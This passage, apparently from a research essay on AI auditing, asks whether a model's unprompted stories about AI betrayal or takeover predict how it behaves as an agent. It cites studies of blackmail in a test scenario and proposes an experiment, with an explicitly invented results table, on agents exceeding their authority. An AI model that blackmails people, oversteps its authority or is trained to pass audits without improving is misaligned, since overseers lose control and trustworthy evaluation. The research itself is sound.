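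Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Reasoning differs from unprompted association, but the risk for an audit is similar. If a developer trains a model to write fewer stories in which machines seize control, the change in its stories is not by itself evidence that the model would behave better with control of a real machine. An association test is more informative if the developer has not trained the model to do well on it.

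### Measuring both on the same models

None of these studies measured both unprompted associations and the behaviour of agents in the same models. Kutasov and colleagues come closest. They trained experimental models on different mixtures and amounts of text about Claude's constitution, then scored each model's answers to open-ended questions and its behaviour in the blackmail scenario. The two scores were highly correlated, and models with better answers tended to blackmail less.

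The correlation between the model's answers and its behaviour is encouraging for predicting an agent's behaviour from text, but the questions were directly about the model's values. A model that has learned its constitution can answer them well without revealing what it associates with AI when nobody asks. The amount of training could also account for the correlation. If training on more text about the constitution improves both the answers and the behaviour, they will rise together even if neither helps predict the other among models with the same amount of training. Comparing models trained on equally large sets of documents would help separate these explanations.

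The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A test of associations should therefore use the same name and system prompt as the deployed agent.

A better test could combine the two approaches. Researchers could start from a base model large enough to use tools and train several versions, adding text about AI late in training, since Tice and colleagues found that this works. One version would get stories about loyal AIs, another stories about treacherous ones, and a third similar stories about people. A fourth would get only the advice data. Each version would then write several hundred stories about AI systems in charge of something, from prompts that don't mention conflict. In separate runs, each would work as an agent in dozens of situations where it could exceed its authority.

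The version with the advice data matters most, because its training should change how it acts more than how it writes about AI. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Version | Stories in which the AI betrays people | Agent tasks in which the model exceeds its authority |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 60% | 20% |
| Stories about loyal AIs | 20% | 8% |
| Advice data | 60% | 2% |

In this invented example, the third version is the safest agent of the three, even though it writes as many tales of betrayal as the untreated model. An auditor who chose between the versions by their stories would pick one that exceeds its authority four times as often as the third. An auditor who saw only the first two versions would probably conclude that stories are a good guide to conduct.
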